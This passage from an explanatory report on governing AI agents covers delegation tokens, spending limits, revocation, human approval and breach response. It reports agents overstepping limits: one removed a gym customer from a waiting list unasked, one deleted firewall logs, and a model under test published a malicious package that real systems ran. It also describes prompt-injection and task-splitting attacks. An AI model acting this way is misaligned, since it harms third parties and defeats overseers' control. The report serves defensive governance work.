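4. The server issues a new token that names her as the subject and the agent in a field called "act". The token also has a scope, such as "approve invoices", and an expiry time.
5. The accounts system checks the server's signature, the scope and the expiry time, and logs both names.
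6. If the agent hands work to its sub-agent, the exchange happens again. The new token has one "act" field nested inside another, so it lists the whole chain.

Muruaga points out that recording a chain of delegation doesn't narrow the authority passed along it. The exchange has no built-in way to set a smaller scope for each recipient, so the company has to arrange that itself. The scope "approve invoices" also leaves out the €5,000 limit. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can describe a specific transaction, but *Overlaying Governance* objects that a token's contents stay fixed after issue while circumstances change.

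Short lifetimes limit how long an outdated token can do harm. If a service checks only the token and doesn't check with the issuer that it is still valid, an agent that makes v requests an hour can make up to v × TTL more after its authority ends, where TTL is the token's lifetime in hours. With a one-hour token, the invented refund agent could issue up to 600 more refunds, worth up to €30,000. With a five-minute token, it could issue up to 50, worth up to €2,500. Tallam cites work by Parakhin that limits the number of uses instead. A token valid for 20 refunds would cap the loss at €1,000, however fast the agent worked. Parakhin calculated that limiting uses cut unauthorised operations by a factor of 120.

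Some tokens can be narrowed by whoever holds them, without contacting the issuer. Macaroons, a format from 2014, do this with a chain of signatures. The issuer uses a secret key k to compute a signature on the token's identifier, and each added restriction c produces a new signature from the last one:

s₀ = H(k, identifier)  sᵢ = H(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

H is a keyed hash, a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The hypothetical invoice agent could take its token for reading files, add "only statements from supplier 212" and "only until 3 p.m.", and pass on the narrowed token with only the final signature. The sub-agent could add restrictions but not remove these, because removing them would require an earlier signature that it never received. The service holding k recomputes the signatures and checks each restriction. Tallam reports that Prakash's narrowable tokens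 for chains of agents took 0.049 milliseconds to verify and withstood all 600 attempted attacks. The issuer has no record of these handovers, so the company should keep the token, or a record of its restrictions, with each action.

None of this stops a thief from using a copied token while it remains valid, as the attackers did with Drift's. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) tie each token to a cryptographic key that stays with the agent, so a copy is useless without the key. They acknowledge that this doesn't help against malicious code running inside the agent, which can also use the key.

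### NIST's concept paper and what followed

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards, including OAuth, to AI agents. The project, described in the draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), would cover how to identify agents, authorise them, link them to the users they act for, log their actions, and track the data that influenced those actions. It would produce a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products.

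In the paper, NIST asked for comments by 2 April on how to handle an agent acting on someone's behalf, how to tie its identity to a human's when a person has to approve an action, and how to issue and revoke its keys. It also asked how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. These questions suggest that OAuth's existing fields had not settled the matter. The first phase would leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not help the invented company deal with a supplier whose own agent sends the invoices.

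NIST staff have since started a series of blog posts on agent identity. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) appeared on 27 August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) on 27 October. The concept paper had also promised to draw on NIST's guidance about protecting tokens, and NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on that subject on 15 September. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines tell government agencies and cloud providers how to secure the issuing, checking and revoking of tokens. The guidelines would be useful against a theft like Drift's, but securing tokens does not by itself determine how much an agent may spend.

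### One purchase split into four invoices

Suppose the invented company orders €18,000 of shelving and the supplier sends four invoices of €4,500. Someone in purchasing may have arranged this to keep the order from reaching the finance director, or the supplier may usually bill that way. Each invoice matches the order and is below €5,000, and the day's total is well below €50,000, so the agent approves all four.

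The finance director presumably meant her limit to apply to a purchase, but the software applies it to an invoice. An aggregate rule adds up related approvals before it compares them with the limit. For all invoices i that belong to one purchase order, with amounts aᵢ, the agent may approve only while

Σ aᵢ ≤ €5,000

The first invoice passes, but the second would bring the total to €9,000, so it goes to a person. Comparing the limit with the value of the whole order would be better still, because it would stop the first invoice too.

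Deciding which approvals belong together is the hard part. If someone split the order as well as the invoice, the company would have to add up everything from one supplier over, say, thirty days. That would also send a regular supplier's small, genuine bills to a person, and it would miss a fraudster who bills under four company names.

*Provable Authority*, a protocol designed by the company ChainIT, stores with each grant the permitted suppliers and purposes, and the spending limits per transaction and in total. In its example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 a month with approved cloud vendors. A monthly limit like this restricts the total damage but would allow an $18,000 purchase split into smaller payments, so the invented company would still need its own rule for each purchase.

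### Two approvals at the same moment

Later in the year, the invented agent has approved €48,000 by mid-afternoon when two invoices of €1,500 arrive together. Two copies of the agent handle one invoice each. Both read the day's total before either approval is recorded, find €2,000 left, and approve. The day ends at €51,000, which is €1,000 over the ceiling, although each check was correct when the software made it. A thief who noticed this could send many requests at once and exceed the ceiling by far more.

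Atomic reservation closes the gap between checking and spending. The software keeps a count r of money reserved for approvals in progress, as well as the amount s already spent. For a new request a and a ceiling L, it carries out one indivisible step:

if s + r + a ≤ L, then add a to r; otherwise refuse

The first request raises r to €1,500, since €48,000 + €1,500 is below the ceiling. The second fails because it would bring the total to €48,000 + €1,500 + €1,500 = €51,000, which is over the ceiling. *Provable Authority* describes an equivalent case in which two requests for $4,000 each are made with $5,000 left in the month, and only one obtains a reservation.

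The protocol reserves the money as part of a longer sequence. The software first computes a digest, a short code calculated from the payer, recipient, amount, bank account and other details, which changes if any of them changes. It then checks the request against the grant and current evidence, reserves the money, and obtains a person's approval if the grant requires it. After these steps, it issues a credential that works once, only for that digest, and expires within seconds or minutes. The payment system recalculates the digest before it pays, so if someone swapped the bank account after approval, the digests would not match and the payment would stop. The agent also may not pay a changed account on its own, which would help in the invented case of the supplier-records agent that replaced genuine bank details with an attacker's.

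If the bank doesn't respond during a payment, the software can't tell whether the money went out, so it should keep the reservation and check with the bank before retrying. Ordinary software attaches the same identifier to each attempt so the bank can recognise a repeat. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* warns that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan, for instance by splitting the payment, in which case the new request would not carry the old identifier.

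Blackburn and colleagues, all executives of ChainIT, describe a design and report no tests of it. The reservation step is a long-established technique, so there is little reason to doubt it. They concede that the protocol won't stop a properly authorised person who has been deceived about an invoice.

### Withdrawing a grant

Expiry is the simplest way to withdraw authority because nobody has to act. But a company that discovers a problem can't wait for the grant to expire, and withdrawing one grant in a chain of delegations is harder than it looks.

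Suppose the invented company's statement-reading agent works for both the invoice agent and a forecasting agent in treasury, and sends foreign statements to a translation agent that another firm runs. The company then withdraws the authority that the invoice agent granted to the reader. Many systems would cut off the reader and every agent below it, which would stop the forecasts even though treasury's grant was still valid. If treasury had never used the reader, both the reader and the translator should lose their authority, but a system that covers only the company's own agents would miss the translator.

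Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly which agents should lose authority. Let G be the graph of all grants, and reach(G) the set of agents that an unbroken path of valid grants connects to a trusted starting point, such as the finance director. Withdrawing a grant e should remove

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

These are the agents whose every path ran through e. A company can't apply the formula to several withdrawals separately and add up the results. If the invented company withdrew both grants to the reader at once, each separate calculation would count the other path as intact, so neither would remove any agents. In about 21% of almost 40,000 simulated sets of withdrawals, this shortcut left at least one agent with authority it should have lost.

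Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each, in LangGraph, a framework for building agent systems. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent received authority from more than one source. They also simulated 1,960 withdrawals. Cutting off everything below the withdrawn grant removed exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases. Stopping at the organisation's boundary was right in 49.0%, but failed in all 880 cases where an agent in another organisation should have lost authority. VERA was right every time because its formula also defines the correct answer. Its rejection of all 760 attempts to forge a withdrawal or hide a grant is better evidence that the software works. The percentages come from controlled workflows and may not carry over to real companies. VERA also does not determine how quickly everyone who needs to know of a withdrawal learns of it.

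The rule that an agent keeps its authority as long as one path survives suits a reorganisation, but it is dangerous after a compromise. If an attacker controls the invented reader, treasury's grant lets the attacker keep using its authority. The company then has to withdraw every grant to the reader at the same time, which requires an inventory that lists them all.

*Overlaying Governance* describes a system that checks the current graph of grants at every request, so a withdrawal takes effect at the next check, without waiting for tokens to expire. In its largest test, with about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took under 7 milliseconds, roughly 30% longer than without agents. The average more than doubled because some checks were much slower. The added delay seems small for approving payments. But even an immediate withdrawal doesn't cancel a request already sent to a bank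 or retrieve information already disclosed.

Software can also widen authority when it should remove it. On the production platform Tallam describes, a user's session was supposed to cover one workspace. When the link to the workspace failed, the system fell back to general access without alerting anyone. In a related fault, it reported that a user had entered a workspace although the restriction had never taken effect. Neither fault involved an attacker. The engineers fixed both by making the request fail whenever the restriction failed.

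### When permitted steps combine into a forbidden result

Each of these checks covers a single grant or action, so agents working together can pass them all and still produce something nobody authorised. In the invented company, one agent is allowed to report how many people work in each department, and another is allowed to report what each department spends on salaries. If a third agent combines the two reports for a manager, the manager learns the exact salary of anyone who is the only employee in their department.

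Tallam uses the term "authorisation propagation" for the wider problem of keeping limits intact as agents delegate work, fetch data and merge results. The problem would remain even if prompt injection were solved, because it arises in the salary example without any agent being misled. Attackers can also exploit it. Tallam cites a study of an attack that splits a legitimate request into subtasks that are harmless individually but together break the organisation's security policy. The attack had a 71% success rate across 14 business scenarios.

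One defence is to check each action against everything the agents have already done in the session. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) proposes this for cases where one agent reads sensitive data and a later one writes it into another application. Muruaga tested a version with a list of prohibited combinations, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external message. The test inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would have resisted the attack. On AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted attacks, the share of attempted data thefts that succeeded fell from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four areas tested. Task performance also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

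Muruaga's guarantee holds only if the list of prohibited combinations is complete. The list would probably omit the salary example, because both steps are ordinary reads and someone would have had to foresee that combining the two reports was sensitive. Tallam considers the general problem unsolved, partly because agents may find new sources as they work and nobody can specify in advance how a language model will combine them.

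Broader rules need less foresight but interfere with ordinary work. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) adopts the "Agents Rule of Two", under which no session may combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and the power to make changes or communicate externally. The restriction stays in force after an agent gives up the access that triggered it, and sub-agents inherit it. The hypothetical invoice agent breaks the rule every day because it reads outsiders' invoices, sees confidential prices and approves payments. The company could have one agent read invoices and another, in a separate session, approve payments from the extracted figures. But the restriction can't carry over when data passes to an unrelated agent, so the second agent would receive a false amount from a forged invoice as an ordinary number.

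## How organisations oversee authority in use

Narrow tokens, spending ceilings and lists of prohibited combinations stop only the problems someone foresaw. For everything else, an organisation relies on oversight, which is the power to see what an agent does, question it, stop it and change what it may do next. A record alone does not provide that power; in the invented company, the inventory would show the invoice agent's €5,000 limit but not that the agent was approving forged invoices. The head of accounts payable oversees the agent only if she can see its approvals in time to act, check the reasons for them, switch the agent off and narrow its permissions. To check a reason, she needs the purchase order and delivery record as well as the agent's own explanation, because a model's written reasoning may not match what led to its action.

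### Approval, monitoring, sampling and renewal

Requiring approval before an agent acts suits actions that are rare, expensive or hard to undo. It takes staff time and delays the work. If a clerk spent three minutes on each of the hypothetical agent's 40 invoices a day, the checks would take two hours a day. Approval fails when the clerk approves invoices without reading them, or sees only the same forged invoice that misled the agent.

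Monitoring during the work suits actions that are too frequent to approve one by one but take effect after a delay. The invented company can withdraw an approval until the payment run at 4 p.m., so an alert at noon is still useful. The company pays for the monitoring software, for someone to answer alerts and for time lost to false alarms. Monitoring fails when the harm is complete before anyone responds, as in the three-minute export from Cloudflare. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also warn that an agent's tools may act outside the part of the system that the organisation monitors.

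Sampling afterwards suits frequent, small actions that staff can reverse. It is cheap, but it easily misses rare faults. Suppose the invented agent approves 200 invoices in a week, two of them fraudulent, and a reviewer checks 20 at random. The chance of finding at least one of the two is

1 − (180/200 × 179/199) ≈ 19%

If 20 of the 200 were fraudulent, the chance would be about 89%. Random sampling can therefore reveal that an agent is generally unreliable, but it will probably miss a single fraud. Checking more invoices from new suppliers, or for amounts just below the limit, would make catching one more likely.

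Periodic renewal covers the whole grant. The owner has to decide again whether the agent should have its authority, which can expose unused permissions and agents whose owner has left. Renewal takes little time, but owners may renew out of habit, and circumstances can change between renewals. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), therefore recommends a review whenever the model, the tools, the business or the law changes. The invented agent's grant runs until 31 March 2027. If its provider replaced the model that January, then without such a review the company would rely for up to three months on a model it had never assessed.

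One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can combine these forms. Dayos, which sells automation software, uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

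Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible, but if a reset lets an attacker into an account, resetting the password again doesn't undo what the attacker did there. A company should judge an action's reversibility by everything the action makes possible.

### Who answers for what

Companies already divide authority among their managers with a delegation-of-authority schedule, a table of what each position may sign and up to what amount. In the invented company, the head of accounts payable may approve up to €15,000, the finance director up to €250,000, and only the board may approve more. Adding a line for the invoice agent with a €5,000 limit seems simple.

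In another IMDA case study, the data-privacy company Terminal 3 does something similar with its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Hardware outside the agent blocks anything beyond those limits.

But a signing schedule relies on facts about people that don't hold for agents. A manager can sign only so many documents a day, so a limit per signature also limits the daily total. The signature identifies someone the company can question and dismiss. A new manager takes over only when the company appoints one, whereas a software update can change an agent's model overnight. The inventory already limits the agent's daily total and names its owner, and it should also record which model the company assessed.

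IMDA divides responsibility among senior decision-makers, product teams, security teams and users, and discusses suppliers separately. The invented company could divide responsibility as follows.

| Who | What they answer for | In the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Which uses of agents the company allows, and how much risk it accepts | Allowing agents to approve payments at all |
| Business owner | The grant, and whether the agent's work still fits it | The head of accounts payable checks samples and renews or narrows the grant |
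| Security team | Basic controls, attack tests and the response to a compromise | Disabling the agent's credential at any hour |
| Supplier | What the contract requires on security, performance and data | Supplying logs and announcing model changes |
| Person who gives a task | Using the agent within company policy and reporting problems | The clerk who uploads a statement reports figures that look wrong |

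A contract with a supplier doesn't relieve the company of responsibility. If a supplier won't provide logs of what its agent did, IMDA advises choosing another product or restricting the agent's use, for example by keeping it away from sensitive data.

More than one person can also be responsible for an agent's action. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, an employee asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has permission, although the employee is not authorised to order the deletion. The employee is responsible for the request, and whoever gave an update agent permission to delete logs is responsible for that decision.

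### What the six cyber security agencies ask for

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published on 1 May 2026, sorts the risks into five groups but arranges its recommendations by stage, from design to operation, so matching the two takes some interpretation.

| Risk group | Example from the guidance | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
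| Privilege | A calendar agent can read everyone's meetings, not only its user's | Grant the least access possible; issue temporary credentials for high-impact actions |
| Design and configuration | An agent relies on an access check from start-up, after an attacker has taken over one of its components | Check every request; isolate agents from one another; extend access in phases |
| Behaviour | An agent deletes firewall logs because a user asked | State what the agent must not do; require human approval for high-impact actions |
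| Structural | One agent's false output spreads to others | Use only approved tools; validate outputs; limit how far a failure can spread |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which caused it | Keep unified logs of exchanges between agents; record sources; assign responsibility for errors |

The agencies want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an agent needs human approval. They recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that several agents and a person approve high-stakes ones. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again listed live monitoring, alerts and a way to halt an agent.

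The agencies' guidance consists of non-binding recommendations, and its disclaimer describes it as general material, not legal advice. The law firm Crowell & Moring nevertheless expects compliance demands to grow. Its client alert, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), advises organisations to keep records of how they reduced their risks. The guidance includes no measurements of how well its recommendations work, and some of them work against each other. For example, the agencies want organisations to monitor all of an agent's operations, including internal processes, but describe the resulting logs as massive and often redundant.

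### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government launched the first version of IMDA's framework on 22 January 2026. MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), identified the risk of automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system too much once it has performed well. Version 1.5 followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Under the framework, organisations should limit risks before they deploy an agent, make people accountable for it, apply technical controls, and prepare users to work with it responsibly.

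IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments, and unusual behaviour. Users may add their own thresholds. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action. The framework goes further than the six agencies in treating the reviewer as a possible point of failure. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because few rejections or very fast answers may mean reviewers have stopped checking.

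Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company could still make parts of either document binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract.

The two documents differ most on which work is suitable for agents. The six agencies would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. IMDA lets each organisation decide whether the risk that remains after its precautions is tolerable, and its case studies include payroll, recruitment and a private bank's checks on where customers' wealth came from. A company that uses an agent to approve invoices is following IMDA's approach, even if its policy cites the six agencies' guidance.

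### Whether a human approver keeps control

Both documents rely on human approval for the most serious actions. The most detailed evidence on how well this works comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which traditionally asked its user before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

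To test reviewers more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, the software replaced a routine approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

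Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a model called a classifier checks each action and blocks those it judges destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands it let through, so adding human review to the classifier would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic sells the product and published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had little to lose, and a finance director approving a payment from her own budget would presumably check more carefully. Anthropic's data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly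 requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have differed in other ways. Even so, a catch rate of one in seven is too low to dismiss as an artefact of the experiment.

Users also choose to let agents act without approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions. A summary on the website jc-aiwiki gives a figure above 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users had apparently moved from approving actions to monitoring the agent, which is still a form of oversight.

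Reviewers may do better when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections will reflect taste rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans. The invented company could have a clerk approve a proposed payment run, with new suppliers and changed bank details at the top, instead of 40 separate invoices.

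The company could also test its reviewers, as Anthropic did. It could add a few false invoices to the clerk's queue, with payment blocked, and count how many the clerk catches. A low rejection rate may mean that the clerk is inattentive or that the agent makes few mistakes, and IMDA's indicators can't distinguish the two.

### Responsibility among several agents

The six agencies also recommend that agents check one another, but *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is less reliable than it sounds. The study compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model. It tested five Claude models, typically with about 30 runs per setting.

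In one task, the agents had to write a program that selects which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 a patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

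Teams of agents chose safety less often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models. A company can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on different work.

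Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. A single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on average across the models. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence is correlational, and another Claude model identified the behaviours from transcripts. In the news task, the same explanation held consistently for only one model.

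Neither having agents review each other's work nor telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety closed the gap in the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to combine a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The safety lead was one agent responsible for the whole system, with the power to change any part of it. In the sepsis task, the combination raised the score by 32 points over an ordinary team. The lead alone added 26 points on average, though its effect varied between models, and the specification alone added 15. In the news task, the combination only partly closed the gap for one model.

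All the models came from Anthropic, and the researchers treated the single agent's choice as the standard, although a hospital might weigh cost and safety differently. The result is still consistent with the hypothetical fraud in which one agent changes a supplier's bank details and another pays a genuine invoice. Each agent does its own job, but neither is responsible for checking that the money goes to the right supplier.

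The invented company could give that job to a lead agent, though a person would still have to answer for it. The lead in the study could alter everyone's work, and an accounts agent with such broad permissions would do great damage if an attacker compromised it. A lead that could only put payments on hold would be safer, but Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test one.

### Wider autonomy and irreversible actions

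If people catch one dangerous command in seven and an automated check catches nine in ten, requiring human approval can make an organisation less safe. It also slows the work. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The delay can also cause harm, so if the invented agent spots a forged invoice at 3:55 p.m., it should be able to hold the payment without waiting for a clerk.

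The case for giving an agent autonomy is weaker when nobody can reverse its actions. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't undo it. The loss was small, but the customer affected had no say in how much freedom the agent had.

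A rough calculation shows where even a poor reviewer is worth the cost. Let q be the chance that an action is harmful, d the chance that the reviewer catches it, L the loss that nobody could recover, and k the cost of the review. Approval pays for itself when

q × d × L > k

Suppose that 1% of the invented company's payments are wrong, a clerk catches 14% of the wrong ones, and each review costs €2 in wages. Reviewing a €48,000 invoice then prevents an expected loss of about €67, while reviewing a €50 refund prevents an expected loss of 7 cents. Review saves more than it costs only for payments above about €1,400. That threshold rises if an automated check has already removed most of the errors or if the bank can usually recover the money.

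The clerk's catch rate also depends on how many requests the company sends for approval. If small refunds no longer needed approval, the clerk would have more attention for large invoices and changed bank details. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems. Its classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, and a single such command could delete a customer database in a live system.

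## What data-breach practice measures, and what it misses

When a company discovers that an agent has acted outside its authority, the closest existing procedure is usually the one for data breaches. Companies developed that procedure for stolen and lost information, and the law sets deadlines for parts of it.

Suppose a line of text hidden in an invoice misleads the invented company's invoice agent. For six working days, the agent approves ten false invoices a day, each for €4,900 and all from one fraudulent firm, and the company pays them. The agent sends no files to anyone and changes no existing records. By the time a clerk notices, the company has lost €294,000.

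### The steps of a breach response

A response team starts by finding the affected systems. It disables the misused credential, saves the logs before the systems overwrite them, and lists everything an intruder could have reached. For the invented company, the list consists of the accounts system, the mailbox for invoices and the agent's memory.

The team then identifies the records in those systems and the people they describe. The number of files is a poor guide to how many people are affected, since one file can hold the details of ten thousand people. The invented company's mailbox contains the names and bank details of 30 suppliers who trade as individuals. EU law protects these details as personal data, but not the details of limited companies.

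This step depends on the logs. *AI Compromise Is a Data Breach*, published by Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling access to files, describes a hypothetical hijacked AI system that retrieves documents for 20 minutes from a store of 500,000. If the logs show only a shared account, nobody can establish which documents the system took, and the organisation may have to notify many people the incident didn't affect. If each log entry identifies the AI system, the user and the document, the organisation can list exactly which documents the system took.

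Next, the team assesses the risk to those people. It considers how sensitive the information is, who obtained it, whether they could read it, and what they could do with it. Finally, the company notifies the regulator and the people at risk, and remedies what it can by replacing passwords, restoring lost data and closing the security gap that allowed the breach.

In the invented case, the team would find that nobody outside the company had obtained the 30 suppliers' details. It would record a low risk to the suppliers, close the file and leave the finance department to deal with the €294,000.

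### What the law requires, and by when

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the breach rule under the US health-privacy law HIPAA, and the disclosure rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have different triggers.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of it, where feasible | The data protection regulator |
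| GDPR | A personal data breach likely to put people at high risk | Without undue delay | The people concerned |
| HIPAA | Acquisition, access, use or disclosure of unsecured health information that the privacy rules do not permit | Without unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days after discovery | The people concerned, and the US health department at the same time if there are 500 or more |
| SEC rule | A material cyber security incident at a listed company | Four business days after the company judges it material | Investors, through a public filing |

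The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, treats a company as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The company's report to the regulator must give the approximate numbers of people and records affected, the likely consequences and the remedies. The company can send this report in stages. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

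HIPAA requires health providers and insurers to presume a breach unless they can show a low probability that the information was compromised. In judging that probability, they must consider at least what the information was, who received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far they have reduced the risk. The 60-day limit for notification starts when the organisation knew of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence, so it can't gain time by not looking.

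The SEC rule covers unauthorised events on a company's information systems that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them, whether or not personal data is involved. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The four days start when the company judges an incident to be material, and the company must make that judgement without unreasonable delay.

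### An argument for starting from authority

The case for assessing a compromised agent differently has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Agents take actions as well as hold data.
2. An action can do serious harm without exposing any record.
3. Duties that depend on personal data can therefore miss serious harm.
4. An assessment must therefore also start from the agent's authority and how the agent used it.

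The argument requires only that agents act, not that they are the first software to do so. A payroll program also acts, moving money every month, though nobody proposes a new kind of assessment when it goes wrong. A more practical difficulty is that Kiteworks insists a compromised AI system is a data breach, not an IT incident. Such systems often have access to far more data than any one employee and can retrieve thousands of documents a minute, so the data may matter most.

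Kiteworks wants investigators to establish which data the system accessed, whose sessions were active, when it happened, and whether each retrieval was within the user's authorisation. Those questions suit an assistant that only searches documents. In the hypothetical case of the invoice agent, investigators could answer all of them without finding any of the 60 false approvals.

Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. An incident that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 suggests that listing an agent's access is not enough to measure a compromise. As the law firm Lowenstein Sandler recounts it, a misconfiguration had left a cyber security test connected to the live internet, and the model under test published a malicious software package in a public registry. In the hour or so that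 the package stayed there, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

The model had not reached any of those 15 systems and had no information about them, so a list of its access would have included none of them. On one system, which belonged to a security company, the code stole credentials, and that part of the incident was an ordinary breach. Investigators found the rest by tracing what the agent had left behind for others to use.

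#### Whether integrity already covers this

Security engineers have long recognised that an incident can cause harm without exposing information. Their textbooks define security as protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability, so that information stays secret, correct and usable. In 1987, the computer scientist David Clark and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that businesses care more about preventing improper changes to their records than about secrecy. They proposed that only approved programs should change important data, and that no one person should control a whole transaction.

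An approved-programs rule would stop someone from editing a bank balance directly, but not the invented agent, which approved all 60 invoices through the proper program from an account with permission to do so. The records, including the log of those approvals, are accurate. The decisions were wrong, so restoring a backup would repair nothing. Clark and Wilson's other rule might have prevented the fraud if somebody else had to confirm that the goods had arrived. That principle is sound, but it stops bad decisions in advance and doesn't help much in finding them afterwards.

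#### Whether the law is really limited to exposed data

The premise about personal data needs the most narrowing. The GDPR covers alteration and loss as well as disclosure. In the invented supplier-records example, an attacker misled the agent into replacing suppliers' bank details. That was a personal data breach if any of those suppliers were sole traders, even if nobody outside the company ever saw their details. HIPAA's definition of a breach does not mention alteration, but the SEC rule covers incidents that jeopardise the integrity of information. The EU's NIS2 directive requires companies in sectors such as energy, transport and healthcare to give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. An incident can qualify because it severely disrupts services or causes serious financial loss.

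Gaps remain, however. The invented company's loss of €294,000 involved no personal data, and a large listed company would probably judge it immaterial. Such gaps matter more when other people bear the loss, because a company that has lost its own money has good reason to investigate even if no law requires it.

Suppose a false note in the memory of the invented refund agent led it to refuse 400 valid requests. The customers would be owed money, and nobody's details would have leaked. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people rights over some fully automated decisions. But a wrong refusal is probably not a "personal data breach", so the duty to notify the regulator within 72 hours may never arise.

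#### What the objections leave standing

Limiting access, dividing tasks and protecting the integrity of records are established principles, and the use of agents is no reason to replace them. Existing practice falls short in measuring influence. A breach team can count the records an intruder copied, and the law calls for that number. But neither breach laws nor the usual procedures provide a comparable way to count the decisions an agent influenced, let alone measure how much it affected each one.

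Starting from an agent's authority at least helps investigators identify which decisions to review. In the refund agent's case, a breach team would look for customers whose details had leaked and find none. An investigator who started with the agent's entry in the authority inventory would see that it could refuse refunds, and would pull every refusal since the earliest point at which the false note could have entered its memory. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from a US law firm, recommends keeping records of agents' permissions, instructions, approvals and actions, and rehearsing an incident in which an agent exceeds its authority, with legal, security and privacy staff and senior executives taking part.

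### An OpenAI agent in an Australian statistics service

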